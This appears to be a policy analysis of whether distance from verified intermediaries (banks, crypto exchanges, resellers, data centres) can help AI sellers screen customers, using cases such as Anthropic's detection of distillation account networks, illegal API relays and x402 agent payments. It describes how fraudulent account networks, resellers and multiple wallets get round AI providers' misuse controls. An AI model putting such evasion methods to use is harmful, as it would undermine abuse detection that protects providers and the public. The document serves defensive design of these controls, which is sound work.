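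OpenAI and Anthropic still want to look at more than one request at a time. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company keeps text from its strongest models for 30 days because some misuse can only be detected across many requests. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted this with Private Safety Processing, a system OpenAI was testing. The system searches for patterns across related requests while the text stays on the customer's own infrastructure, or on OpenAI's with the customer holding the encryption key. OpenAI's staff see the type and severity of an alert but not the text, unless the customer shares it. Anthropic has since begun to introduce an option for customers to store monitoring data in cloud storage they control.

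These systems weaken the privacy objection because they show that a company can look for patterns without its staff reading the text. They might even connect accounts, since OpenAI lists coordination between accounts among the risks that a single request may not reveal. But such a connection would mean that two accounts seemed to be working together, and the company would have to examine what customers do to find it. A hop count was attractive because a seller could use it to decide whom to admit without examining customers closely. Many customers would find a record of what people wrote and who later used it more intrusive than a passport check.

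It would also miss anyone who ran a freely downloadable model on their own computer. On rented chips, Avellar and Grunewald note that some of the most worrying uses, such as developing weapons of mass destruction, may not need exceptional amounts of computing power. Some groups could get enough from domestic suppliers or smuggled chips, and would never appear in the shared records.

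## What other records connect AI accounts, and what would distance mean in them?

Usage records don't connect AI customers to each other, but other records do. For example, two accounts may share a payment card, or two companies may have the same owner. A seller could try counting hops in at least four graphs built from such links.

| Graph | Nodes | Links | Who can see it | Possible verified intermediary |
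|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | Customers, banks and sellers | Payments | Each bank and seller, for its own part | The bank or card issuer |
| Shared details | Accounts | Use of the same device, network address or payment method | The AI company, for its own accounts | An account whose owner has passed an identity check |
| Resale | AI companies, resellers and users | Sales of access | Each party, for those it buys from and sells to | An authorised reseller that checks its customers |
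| Ownership and leases | Companies, their owners and data centres | Ownership of a company, or rental of chips | Company registries, owners and data-centre operators, each in part | A data-centre operator that has checked its tenants |

### Payments put almost everyone one hop from a bank

When someone pays for AI access with a bank card, the bank has the same role as the exchange in Circle's score, because it has usually already checked the customer's identity. In the US, the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 required financial institutions to identify the parties to large cash transactions and keep records (Kurshan and Shen, *Graph Computing for Financial Crime and Fraud Detection*, 2021). If a customer does harm, police can take the AI company's payment record to the bank and ask whose card it was.

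A few customers are further from a bank. If an employee pays with the employer's card, the bank can name only the company, and the company has to name the employee. Someone who uses a gift card or a free plan may have no path to a bank.

Most customers, though, are one hop away whether or not they are honest. Suppose 98% of ordinary customers and 95% of wrongdoers pay with a card in their own name. Failing this test would multiply the odds that a customer is a wrongdoer by 2.5, which makes it a stronger flag than Circle's, but it would catch only 1 wrongdoer in 20. Passing would lower the odds by only 3%.

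The real figures may be worse, because criminals have bank accounts too. Kurshan and Shen cite a US Treasury estimate that 99.9% of the criminal money people try to deposit in the US gets into secure accounts. The estimate covers money, not people, so it is only a rough guide to how many wrongdoers could pay by card. If 99.9% of them could, a pass would lower the odds of wrongdoing by at most 0.1%, even if every honest customer passed.

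Payment records are therefore more useful for finding a wrongdoer afterwards than for deciding whom to admit. In Circle's terms, most people who pay an AI company by card already have an easily attainable identity. OpenAI and Anthropic still ask some paying customers for passports, which suggests they want something a card payment doesn't give them.

Tracing longer chains of payments wouldn't help the seller much. It would need to know who had paid its customer, and who had paid that person. Banks keep those records private, whereas a public ledger shows payments to anyone. Even with every bank's records, the seller would find little variation in distance, because banks have checked the identity of nearly everyone in the chain.

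### Shared details lead from one bad account to others

AI companies also look for accounts that have something in common, such as a card, a device or an IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection). Suppose a company bans account A for fraud. Accounts B and C share A's card, and D shares a device with C. B and C are one hop from A, and D is two. A reviewer would sensibly look at B and C first. This method works even if all four accounts are under false names.

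Measuring distance from a verified account in this graph would give strange results. If a student has passed a passport check, lives alone and uses her own laptop and card, her account shares nothing with anyone else's. An honest unverified customer in the same position has no path to any verified account. An unverified account one hop from a verified one may belong to a housemate, but it may also be the verified person's own second account. A seller that trusted accounts close to verified ones would therefore reward people who verified once and then opened more accounts. OpenAI's limit of one verification per person is meant to prevent that.

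The best-documented test dates from February 2026, when Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese AI laboratories of using Claude's answers to train their own models. Training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one is called distillation. It is common and legitimate, and companies often use it to make smaller versions of their own models, but Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China and its terms forbid this use. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

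| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | Evidence that Anthropic reported |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Synchronised traffic, shared payment methods, and request data that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Request data that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Request data, signs in the technical infrastructure, and timing that matched the company's public product plans |

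The averages help explain why Anthropic needed to look at groups of accounts. Sixteen million exchanges spread over 24,000 accounts is fewer than 700 each, which a busy programmer could reach. Some accounts were much busier. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts, so they must have averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each. The text of a single request wouldn't necessarily have looked suspicious either. Anthropic gives an example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. Anyone might write that, but the company saw variations on such prompts arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

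Payment information that looks harmless in one graph can look suspicious in another. If the DeepSeek accounts' shared payment methods were bank cards, each account was one hop from a bank, just like an honest customer's. The accounts were detected because they shared payment methods and also sent synchronized traffic.

Anthropic doesn't say whether it usually found the suspicious prompts or the shared details first, but it worked outwards from accounts that looked bad and doesn't mention distance from trusted customers. It found the MiniMax campaign early enough to be useful, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, it saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

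If anything, the case shows the risk of trusting accounts by association. According to Anthropic, the people who set up fraudulent accounts most often exploited its routes for educational users, security researchers and start-ups. An educational account gets some of its credibility from a university, much as a wallet one hop from an exchange gets some from the exchange. Anthropic responded by strengthening verification on these routes.

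Measuring distance from known bad accounts can cast suspicion on honest customers. Suppose 5,000 people use Claude on a university network and Anthropic bans one of them. The other 4,999 are now one hop from a banned account, though nearly all have done nothing wrong. A link through a payment card that five accounts share is much better evidence, so a sensible score gives less weight to details that many accounts share. Even then, an honest customer may be close to a wrongdoer because they share a house or an employer.

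Outsiders also can't tell how often Anthropic links accounts wrongly, because the figures are its own and it gives no count of honest customers who came under suspicion. A careful group can evade detection by keeping its accounts from sharing details, but this takes money and effort for every account. Kurshan and Shen argue that organised financial criminals like to repeat whatever is efficient, which gives graph methods a pattern to find. The same is probably true of anyone who runs thousands of AI accounts.

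The graph also has gaps when a group spreads its accounts across several companies. The networks in the 2026 case used both Anthropic's API and other companies' cloud platforms. In some cases, other companies that had seen the same actors confirmed Anthropic's findings, and Anthropic now shares technical indicators with AI laboratories, cloud providers and authorities. Measuring distance from good accounts would require pooling every customer's records, which is much more intrusive than sharing a list of suspicious cards and addresses.

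### Resellers hide the length of the chain

Resale chains look most like the wallet chains that Circle measured, because each extra reseller puts the user one hop further out and gives an investigator one more party to question. A seller could treat authorised resellers that check their customers as verified intermediaries, and be more suspicious of users further from them.

The openly documented part of this graph is fairly easy to draw. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) uses a dataset of relationships between named organisations to build a tree of the companies that OpenAI supplies with models and the companies they supply in turn. Tracing a long chain often takes seconds. But the tree includes only established relationships backed by explicit evidence, and an illegal reseller has good reason to avoid leaving such evidence.

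A user two hops away may also be doing nothing wrong. *KeyPooling* (2026) summarises OpenAI's terms as forbidding customers to share, rent or resell accounts and to buy, sell or transfer API keys. The terms allow customers to build products on the API for their own users. Someone who asks a shop's chatbot about a refund and someone who rents a stranger's OpenAI account are therefore both two hops from OpenAI, but OpenAI permits only the first arrangement.

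Illegal resale has become a security problem. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, published on 24 November 2026 by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises on cyber attacks, reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI. Attackers were using software originally designed to test an organisation's defences, which can search for weaknesses and try to exploit them with little human help. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the agency's officials as writing that attackers ran these tools cheaply with "capable open models or illegal API resellers". The results ranged from outages to attackers gaining control of systems.

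When an attacker goes through a reseller, the AI company sees only the reseller, which can look like many ordinary customers. In the copying case, Anthropic found that one resale network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned one account, another took its place. Links between the accounts could have exposed the network, but distance from Anthropic couldn't, because each account would have looked like a direct customer in Anthropic's records.

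The NCSC evidence doesn't show how many attackers used resellers and how many ran open models, which anyone can download and which a resale graph wouldn't cover. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC found the attacks noisy and easy to detect, so their targets may be more likely than the AI companies to spot them.

Buyers can't trace the chain of intermediaries from their end either. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 "relays", services that resell access to GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. A relay decrypts each request, decides where to send it and passes back an answer. The buyer usually can't see what the relay forwards, and if several intermediaries handle a request, a faulty answer doesn't show which of them caused the fault.

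Wu and colleagues sent the same questions to the relays and to the official services, and compared the accuracy of the answers. Among relays that charged less than the official price, 7 of 10 differed from the official service on at least one model. Among those that charged the same or more, 2 of 10 did. The gap between the two groups could be chance (p = 0.07). Differing from the official service also doesn't prove that a relay had substituted another model, because changed settings can have the same effect. The team repeated the test 11 to 18 days later on 35 combinations of relay and model, and seven had started or stopped differing from the official service. A map of who supplied whom could therefore soon be out of date, even if it was right when drawn.

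An AI company that wanted to measure resale chains would have to rely on resellers' own records, which are not always accurate. Wu and colleagues found that, for identical requests, five of the relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did. They confirmed that customers of one relay paid for the extra tokens, but couldn't tell whether the relay had added text to the requests or only changed the count. A company that can't trust a relay's token count has little reason to trust its customer list. Wu and colleagues accuse nobody of malice. They chose the relays partly for convenience, so the figures don't represent the whole market.

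The relays' customers are still traceable in principle. Most of the relays in the study had to accept a credit card or PayPal, with a minimum deposit of no more than $15, so many of their customers are one hop from a bank. But the AI company sees only what the relay or its supplier pays for its own account, so an investigator would need the relay's cooperation to trace a harmful request to the card that paid for it. In their study of shadow APIs, Zhang and colleagues found that such sellers typically take payment through personal accounts on services such as Alipay and WeChat. Only one of the 17 had a valid company registration, and four had shut down by the time the researchers wrote up their results, so an investigator might find nobody left to ask.

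A company that could measure every user's true distance would find many harmless people far away. Zhang and colleagues searched the published code of papers from two leading conferences and found that 21 of the 92 projects that used language-model APIs used at least one shadow API. Most of the researchers who relied on these services worked in places such as China, where the official services restrict access. A long distance would be some evidence that a user is in a country the company doesn't serve, which matters if the company has to enforce that restriction. It would be weaker evidence that the user is planning an attack, because researchers who want cheap or otherwise unavailable models buy from the same kind of seller as attackers.

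### A stolen account keeps its owner's score

Resellers pass on access that they have bought or obtained by fraud. A thief can instead take over someone else's account. If the owner pays with a bank card and has passed a passport check, the account is still linked to that card and check after the theft, so its distance from every verified intermediary stays the same.

This can make a distance score point to the wrong person. Police who follow the payment will reach the victim's bank and then the victim, as they would in many cryptocurrency scams. If short distances also brought better access, thieves would have more reason to steal accounts with good scores.

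Thefts can go unnoticed for a long time. Kurshan and Shen cite figures showing that victims or their banks took more than four months to discover nearly 58% of identity thefts, and more than two years to discover about a quarter. The figures predate 2021 and cover identity theft in general. An AI customer may notice sooner if the thief runs up a large bill, but a little extra use is easy to miss in a busy company's account.

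API keys are especially exposed because a program can use one without anyone logging in. Attackers are also getting better at finding them. The NCSC, as quoted by Martin, warns that AI can take minutes to find a forgotten key that "might once have gone unnoticed for years".

Fraudsters can also invent a customer. Kurshan and Shen describe synthetic identities, which combine real details, such as a social security number, with made-up ones, and can have good credit scores. If a bank accepts such an identity and issues a card, the cardholder is one hop from a verified intermediary. But the name in the bank's records belongs to nobody, or to someone whose details were used, so it doesn't help police find the fraudster.

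An identity check can fail in the same ways, since it is normally done once and the account may be stolen later. But a seller can repeat the check by asking whoever is using the account for a new selfie, or by requiring a physical security key at each login, as OpenAI does for individuals in its cyber programme. Recalculating the hop count would give the same answer, because the theft doesn't change the payments used to calculate it.

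Shared details are more likely to reveal a theft. A stolen account may suddenly connect from a device or address its owner has never used, which is more suspicious if a banned account has used the same device. A new device alone is weak evidence because honest customers travel and replace their phones. A stolen API key may be even harder to detect if the owner's programs already run on many machines.

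### Ownership and leases show who controls a customer

A graph of companies can link each company to its owners and each tenant to the data centre that rents it chips. Suppose a data centre in Malaysia rents chips to a local company. A holding company in Singapore owns the tenant, and a company headquartered in China owns the holding company. The tenant is one hop from the data centre and two from its ultimate parent in China.

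Every tenant is one hop from the data-centre operator, the natural choice of verified intermediary, so distance from the operator can't distinguish one tenant from another. Distance from a Chinese parent isn't much more useful, because the group could add three holding companies to the chain and move the tenant from two hops away to five without changing who controls it. A seller with a duty to exclude Chinese-owned companies needs to know where the ownership chain ends, which a hop count doesn't show.

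The size of each shareholding also matters. If company P owns 60% of Q, and Q owns 60% of R, then P can normally control R through Q, although its indirect share of R is only 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%. Counting hops would put P two hops from R and an investor who directly owns 1% of R only one hop away, even though that investor has no control over R.

In December 2023, Chinese companies could still lawfully rent chips restricted under US export controls. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023), published that month, proposed that cloud companies check customers who used more than 10^26 operations and refuse those on the Entity List. At 10^15 operations per second for each chip, 10,000 chips would take about 116 days to perform that many. Billing records can show that a customer has passed the threshold, but a cloud company needs to know which company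 the customer is to apply the Entity List.

For customers below the threshold, Heim and Egan suggested that cloud companies report every six months the total computing power contracted for in each region. These totals would reveal less about individual customers, and a sharp rise in one country could be an early warning. But if a Chinese company rents through a subsidiary in Singapore, its use could be counted in Singapore's total, and the government would miss the link to China.

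The November 2026 chip rule later targeted the renting of chips through other countries. It depends on where a customer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters. Stan connects the rule's background with Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of passing on Nvidia chips. Distance from a reputable supplier couldn't show whether the suspicion is correct, because a company that buys directly from the supplier is one hop away whatever it does with the chips afterwards. An investigator would have to find out who owned the company, who received or rented the chips and who controlled those customers.

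The same question applies to model access, because Anthropic also excludes Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. An ownership check can enforce this rule against a subsidiary that applies under its own name. But the three laboratories used accounts that resale services ran for them. Checking the account holder would at best have identified the reseller's owners, and Anthropic would still have needed the links between accounts to find out who was using Claude.

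A seller has to identify the customer to use an ownership graph, but not to use a graph of shared cards or devices. It can see that two accounts use the same card without knowing whose it is, but it can't look up a company's parent without the company's name or registration number. The seller could ask an outside firm to look up the parent and return only an attestation that the ultimate parent isn't in a restricted country. The seller would then hold fewer records, but the outside firm would still have to identify the company and trace its owners.

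## Does the method work where AI is bought with cryptocurrency?

Some sellers of AI compute and model access accept cryptocurrency. The earlier transfers of a wallet that pays them are public, so these sellers could count the wallet's hops from an exchange, as Circle does, without collecting new records. But these sellers make up a very small part of the AI market, and little of what they sell is at the frontier.

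### What a wallet can buy

Akash is an online marketplace, run on its own blockchain, where data centres and individuals rent out spare chips. Javed's *2025 Year in Review*, published by Akash, reports that customers spent $3.15 million there in 2025, including $806,726 in USDC. TokenPost's *Akash Activates Burn-Mint Model to Link Compute Demand With AKT Value* reports that lease revenue fell 45% to $253,250 in the first quarter of 2026. Customers used 84 graphics chips on average, and the 58 providers had 334 available. AMBCrypto later counted 217 chips.

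These amounts are tiny. An Nvidia H100 rents for about $2.82 an hour, according to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, so the quarter's revenue would have been enough to rent about 42 of them continuously. Gerut (2026) reported in *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites ‘sold out’ capacity* that CoreWeave, a cloud company specialising in AI chips, had a backlog of $104 billion in August 2026. Even if all 334 of Akash's available chips had been H200s, they would have had less than half the capacity at which the November export rule starts to apply.

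Most of the chips on Akash Network probably weren't H200s. Akash's *High-Performance Compute for Enterprise AI* advertises reserved Nvidia data-centre chips, including the B300, B200, H200, H100 and A100. But Nanos, Nishball and Patel report in *Akash Network* that they couldn't rent an H100 or H200 when they reviewed cloud providers, and that their requests for consumer graphics cards failed too. Javed reports in *Q1 2026 Report* that Akash began signing up people in early 2026 who want to rent out gaming cards, such as the RTX 4090, from home.

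Other marketplaces ask for very little information. According to its *How to Rent GPUs Without KYC or Identity Verification*, GPUFlow rents chips from the RTX 3090 to the A100, for about $0.35 to $2.40 an hour, to anyone who connects a wallet with money in it, and doesn't require an email address. GPUFlow says its competitor Vast.ai asks renters only for an email address, while RunPod asks for more information as customers spend more.

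Buyers can also pay for model access with cryptocurrency. OpenRouter sells credits through a Coinbase checkout page, and Cloudflare's *Stablecoin payments* describes a similar page, hosted by the payment company Stripe, where customers can pay for Cloudflare services in USDC. A seller that uses such a page depends on the payment company to report which wallet paid. Own Your Mind's *Compute providers are climbing the stack* (2026) reports that Aethir, a network of rented chips, began selling API access to models such as DeepSeek V4 in June 2026. Anyone can download these models, so a buyer whom Aethir refused could run the same model elsewhere. OpenRouter matters more for access control because it also sells access to closed frontier models.

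### How software agents pay

A newer way to pay is x402, a protocol from Coinbase that lets a program pay for each request it makes. When an AI agent (a program that uses a model to carry out tasks) requests paid data from a server, the server replies with a price and the web error code 402, "Payment Required". The agent signs an authorisation to pay in USDC, and a service called a facilitator submits it to the blockchain and pays the network fee. The signature proves that the buyer controls the wallet. The seller has to look up the wallet that signed, because the facilitator submits transactions for many buyers from the same address.

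*Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026) lists rivals to the x402 protocol from Google, Visa, and Stripe (with Tempo Labs), but finds that x402 had by far the most traffic. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) counts 136.7 million x402 payments on the blockchain Base between September 2025 and June 2026. The payments came from 491,587 wallets and totaled $44.1 million, an average of 32 cents each.

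Few of these payments were clearly purchases. In 21% of them, which carried 54% of the value, wallets paid themselves or sent money round a closed loop. Another 64% stayed within groups of connected wallets, most of which had received their first funds from the same source. Only $187,861 demonstrably reached a service in Coinbase's catalogue, although as much as $20.3 million could have been genuine. If buyers had spent all the genuine money on H100s, they could have rented between 10 and 1,070 for the 280 days of the study. The real amount of compute was smaller, since agents also use x402 to buy data and other services.

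The x402 payments don't form a useful graph by themselves. Ling and colleagues found a "forest" of separate stars, in which many wallets pay one recipient and hardly any pay more than one. Among the 40 largest recipients, a typical pair had no payers in common. An AI company's usage records have much the same shape, so any variation in distance has to come from how each wallet got its coins.

### The screening that sellers already use

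Coinbase runs a facilitator that has handled more than 100 million x402 payments, worth $28 million in total. The facilitator declines payments from wallets that are under US sanctions or that Coinbase considers high-risk. Sellers can also buy a check on a single wallet. BlockSec's *x402 · pay-per-request compliance API* offers three levels of check on nine blockchains: a label for the wallet's owner, a quick risk score, or a full report. An agent can pay for the check through x402.

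Sanctions lists and high-risk labels flag links to known wrongdoing, so distance from an exchange would add different information. A seller could probably build a one-hop version of this measure from labels like BlockSec's, by checking whether any wallet that has paid the buyer belongs to an exchange.

Counting more than one hop is harder. Circle measured distances only on Ethereum and left other blockchains to later research. Base, Solana and Akash each have their own ledger, and a buyer's coins may have crossed from one to another. Since March 2026, a customer's payment on Akash buys the network's own coin, AKT, which the system destroys and replaces with a dollar-priced token for the provider. A search that followed transfers backwards from the provider would stop at that replacement, so it has to start from the customer's wallet.

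### A seller with 10,000 buyers

Suppose a seller rents out H100s for USDC. When a buyer signs a payment, the seller asks whoever keeps the list of EAIs whether an exchange has ever paid that wallet directly, and gets a signed answer. If so, the wallet is "near" and its owner can spend up to $500 a month, enough to run one H100 for about a week. If not, the wallet is "far", and its owner can either leave a refundable $200 deposit and spend up to $100 a month, or show documents and get the full limit.

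Suppose 10 of 10,000 buyers are malicious and each buyer has one wallet. At Circle's rates, 44% of ordinary wallets and 83% of malicious ones would be far from verified intermediaries.

| | Ordinary buyers | Malicious buyers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near: $500 limit at once | 5,594 | 2 | 5,596 |
| Far: deposit or documents | 4,396 | 8 | 4,404 |
| Total | 9,990 | 10 | 10,000 |

The seller would burden about 550 ordinary buyers for each malicious one it flagged. If all 4,396 chose the deposit, their deposits would total about $880,000.

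A malicious buyer who is flagged can still get in by paying the deposit. If all eight flagged buyers give up when asked for one, the seller admits only the other two. If half of the eight pay, it admits six, and if they all pay, it admits all ten. Someone who has stolen millions can easily afford $200. The seller can keep the deposit of a buyer it catches, but much of the harm people do with AI happens where the seller can't see it.

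Some honest buyers would leave too. If one in ten of those with far wallets went elsewhere, the seller would lose 440 customers. If half of the eight malicious buyers also left, that would be 110 honest customers lost for each malicious buyer stopped.

The lower limit helps even if no malicious buyer gives up. Without the scheme, ten malicious buyers could each spend $500 a month, or $5,000 in total. The scheme limits eight of them to $100, which reduces the total to $1,800.

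The score also does better than chance. If the seller asked a random 44% of buyers for a deposit, it would flag about four malicious buyers instead of eight, while asking the same share of honest ones. Compared with asking everyone, using the score spares 5,594 ordinary buyers the deposit but misses two malicious ones. A seller already planning to demand deposits could reasonably prefer the score to either alternative.

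All these figures depend on Circle's rates, which may not apply to AI buyers. The 44% failure rate is for large wallets. About 62.5% of the smallest wallets fail, and these are a better match for people who rent a chip for an afternoon. At that rate, the seller would burden 6,244 ordinary buyers. Agents' wallets might fail even more often, since a company that runs agents often pays them from its own wallet, which puts them at least two hops from an exchange unless an exchange has also paid them directly. The 83% is just as doubtful, because it describes people who attacked financial software, and nobody has measured the rate for people who misuse AI.

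### What the seller still doesn't know

The person who pays may not be the person who uses the chips. Akash lets several people fund the same job, so a sponsor can pay for a developer's chips without controlling them, and the seller may then be scoring the sponsor rather than the developer. The owner of a lease can also give a contractor temporary access. Customers who pay Akash by card use a wallet that Akash's service manages for them, so a seller learns little about them from the wallet's distance from an exchange.

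The payment doesn't show what the buyer wants either. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) notes that the request behind an x402 payment never appears on the blockchain, where the payment looks like any other authorised transfer of USDC. An outsider can't tell whether 32 cents bought a weather forecast or a few minutes on a chip. The seller knows which service it sold but may not know what the customer did with it. Akash, for instance, advertises confidential computing, which uses the hardware to protect customers' work.

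Multiple wallets are the most serious problem for spending limits. A malicious buyer with an exchange account can withdraw $10 to each of ten wallets. All ten wallets then count as near, so the buyer can spend a total of $5,000 a month through them, as much as all ten malicious buyers could spend without the scheme.

Ling and colleagues found operators with far more wallets than that. One put in $10,000 and gave 337 wallets $40 or $50 each. If an exchange had funded that operator, its wallets would be two hops out, which counts as far under Circle's rule. A seller that relaxed the rule to two hops, to make access easier for honest agents, would give the 337 wallets a combined limit of $168,500 a month. Three other wallets paid themselves 27 million times in November 2025, a fifth of all the x402 payments in the study. Their first money came from the exchanges Binance and Gate, so they would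 probably count as near. Faking sales is different from misusing AI, but people who do either may want many wallets that look respectable.

The seller could try to remedy this by treating all wallets with the same funder as one buyer. But Ling and colleagues point out that legitimate companies also fund thousands of customers' agents from a single wallet, and all those customers would then share one $500 limit. To tell such a company from a single buyer with many wallets, the seller would have to ask the company about its customers.

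### A trial of the score

A seller could begin testing the score's usefulness without inconveniencing anyone. It would record each new buyer's distance at the first purchase but ignore it when deciding how to treat them. It would also record the data ordinary fraud checks use, such as the buyer's device, network address, account age and sanctions check result. After three months, reviewers who hadn't seen the distances would decide which accounts had broken the rules.

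The seller would then build two detectors from the earlier buyers' data, one with the distance and one without, and test both on later buyers. Both could be set to flag the same share of honest buyers, such as 5%. If the ordinary checks caught 60 of 100 abusive accounts and adding the distance raised that to 70, the distance would be useful. If both detectors caught 60, the seller should drop the distance, even if far wallets were more often abusive, because the other checks would already catch the same accounts. The seller should record the distance at the first purchase because later payments could change it, and using later data has inflated the results of other blockchain detectors.

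The trial would need many buyers. If it included only 10 malicious buyers and 8 of them had far wallets, the true share of malicious buyers with far wallets could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. Measuring that share to within five percentage points would take around 200 malicious buyers, or 200,000 buyers in all if 1 in 1,000 is malicious. Several sellers would probably have to pool their results, because x402 had fewer than half a million paying wallets on Base in nine months, and many of those belonged to the same operators.

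The score should also be compared with what a seller can learn by watching its customers. Ling and colleagues found that wallets paying advertised services were much busier at some times of day than others, while wallets involved in faked or internal payments were active at a steady rate around the clock. They measured how well timing separates the groups using AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen suspect wallet looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing scores 0.5. Timing scored 0.85 against the provably fake payers and 0.78 against the connected groups, while Circle's near-or-far flag works out at about 0.70. The comparison is loose because the two tests were designed to detect different kinds of behaviour. Timing also has limits, since an honest agent may work all night and the method needs a payment history. Ling and colleagues used only wallets with at least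 50 payments. The score is therefore most likely to be useful at the first purchase, before the seller has any behaviour to watch.

If the score passed that test, the seller would need a second trial in which the score determined who paid a deposit. It would announce the rule, then divide new buyers at random into three groups. The first group would pay no deposits, the second would pay deposits for far wallets, and the third would pay the same number of deposits, assigned at random. Comparing the last two groups would show whether the score adds anything to the effect of the deposit itself. The seller would count abuse, lost customers and wallets that had received their first exchange payment just before the purchase. A jump in such wallets would suggest that buyers were adapting, and the seller could then check whether malicious buyers were adapting faster.

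Even a good result would cover only abuse that reviewers could detect, such as reselling access or attacking other computers from a rented chip.

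## Is the score private, and is it fair?

A seller that counts hops instead of collecting passports keeps fewer documents but may learn more about its customers' money. The exchange still holds their passports, which a court can order it to produce. Circle calls its method privacy-preserving because most people don't have to identify themselves to the firm that uses the score, and because the score uses only payments that anyone can already see. That reasoning holds for the ledger alone, but an AI seller also has the customer's account and can link it to those payments.

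### What the seller learns

Suppose a translator named Ana buys API credit with USDC from her own wallet. The seller wants to know only whether an exchange has ever paid that wallet. To find out, it needs the wallet's address, and anyone with the address can see every payment into or out of the wallet, including her clients' fees and her donations. The seller can link this history to her email address and her use of the model, and can keep reading the ledger after she closes her account.

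Such histories are sensitive enough that in December 2025 Circle was preparing to launch USDCx, a version of its dollar coin that obscures them, with the blockchain Aleo. According to Weiss (2025), in *Circle stablecoin for ‘banking-level privacy’ to launch on Aleo blockchain*, banks' clients largely don't want outsiders to see their balances and payments.

A payment company could check the distance itself and tell the seller only whether Ana had passed. But the seller might still be able to find her wallet from outside information. *Pseudonymity at Risk* (Smirnov, Schmid and Victor, 2026) gives the example of the cryptocurrency platform Celsius, whose bankruptcy court documents listed customers' names beside their transactions. The documents hid the wallet addresses but gave each transaction's date, coin and exact amount. In a simulation on Ethereum data, those three facts were enough to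 identify potentially more than 85% of depositors.

An AI seller's billing records contain the same three facts. Its customers would be harder to single out because many pay the same round sum, but repeated purchases narrow the search. Suppose 30,000 customers each top up by $20 about once a month, on random days, and pay an address known to be the seller's. Around 1,000 wallets pay on any given day, so knowing one of Ana's payment dates narrows the search to about 1,000 wallets. About 34 wallets match two of her dates, and usually only hers matches four. A thief who stole the billing records could therefore recover many customers' payment histories, even if the seller had never stored a wallet address.

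Whether this is worse than handing over a passport depends on the wallet. A passport scan gives the seller Ana's name, birth date, nationality and face, which she can't easily change. Her payment history may reveal more about her life, but she can start a new one. If she withdraws $50 from an exchange to a new wallet and spends it only on AI, the seller sees one withdrawal and its own sales. The exchange pays many customers from the same pooled wallets, so the seller can't trace the withdrawal back to her other payments. Her new wallet is one hop from an exchange and reveals less than a passport would.

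Someone without an exchange account may have to fund a new wallet from an old one, and the transfer links the two on the ledger. The score is therefore most private for people who have already shown their identity documents to an exchange.

Foreign customers may also care which country's companies hold their documents. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) reports that a group of French AI experts warned President Emmanuel Macron about US plans for identity checks on cloud customers. The experts were worried about privacy and trade secrets. A hop count would keep a French customer's documents out of an American cloud company's files, but if the customer used an American exchange, US authorities could demand the documents from that exchange.

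### What the exchange and the keeper of the list learn

Ana's exchange knows her name and which wallet it paid. The seller doesn't have to contact the exchange, so nobody tells the exchange that she is buying AI. The exchange can still find out if it knows the seller's address, because the ledger shows where her coins went next. Circle recommends that exchanges monitor transaction patterns. But a bank learns much the same from a card payment, so most customers would be no worse off in this respect than they are now.

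The score may also involve a firm that keeps the list of wallets within one hop of an exchange. If Ana needs a signed attestation for each purchase, that firm learns when she buys and, if each attestation names its recipient, from whom. An attestation that lasted a month would reveal less. A list published on the blockchain would let the seller check her wallet without asking anyone, but it would also show everyone which wallets an exchange could probably link to a name. Circle leaves open who should maintain the list.

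### What an investigator can join together

The scheme deters abuse only if an investigator can connect Ana's name at the exchange with her activity at the seller. The privacy risk depends largely on how many other people's records the investigator collects in the process.

*United States v. Richard Gratkowski* (2020), a ruling by the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, describes one way to link Bitcoin payments to a person. Agents investigating a child-abuse website used a tracing service to find the site's Bitcoin addresses. They then sent Coinbase a subpoena for information on every customer who had paid any of those addresses. Unlike a search warrant, a subpoena doesn't require a judge to find probable cause. Coinbase identified Gratkowski as one of those customers, and the agents used this to get a warrant to search his house.

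The same method would work on an AI seller's customers. Anyone who knows the seller's address can list the wallets that have paid it, and an agency could ask exchanges to name the owners. Card payments create no such public list.

Exchanges also receive much broader demands. In 2016 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, sought information on 500,000 Coinbase customers, according to InvestmentNews' *Supreme Court slaps down challenge to IRS summons for Coinbase user data*. After Coinbase resisted, the IRS reduced its demand to 14,355 accounts with at least $20,000 of one type of transaction in a year, according to the First Circuit's *Harper v. Werfel* (2024). The IRS still asked for wallet addresses and copies of passports or driving licences. A court ordered Coinbase to provide names, birth dates, addresses, taxpayer numbers and transaction records, but not the identity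 documents. James Harper, one of the customers, who said he had properly reported all his Bitcoin, sued and lost. The Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal in June 2025.

Both appeals courts relied on the third-party doctrine, a rule from the 1970s that people generally have no constitutional right to privacy in information they voluntarily give to a company such as a bank. The Fifth Circuit also found no such right in the public ledger. The First Circuit accepted that identifying a customer "opens a potentially wide window" into that person's finances, but considered the records similar to a bank's.

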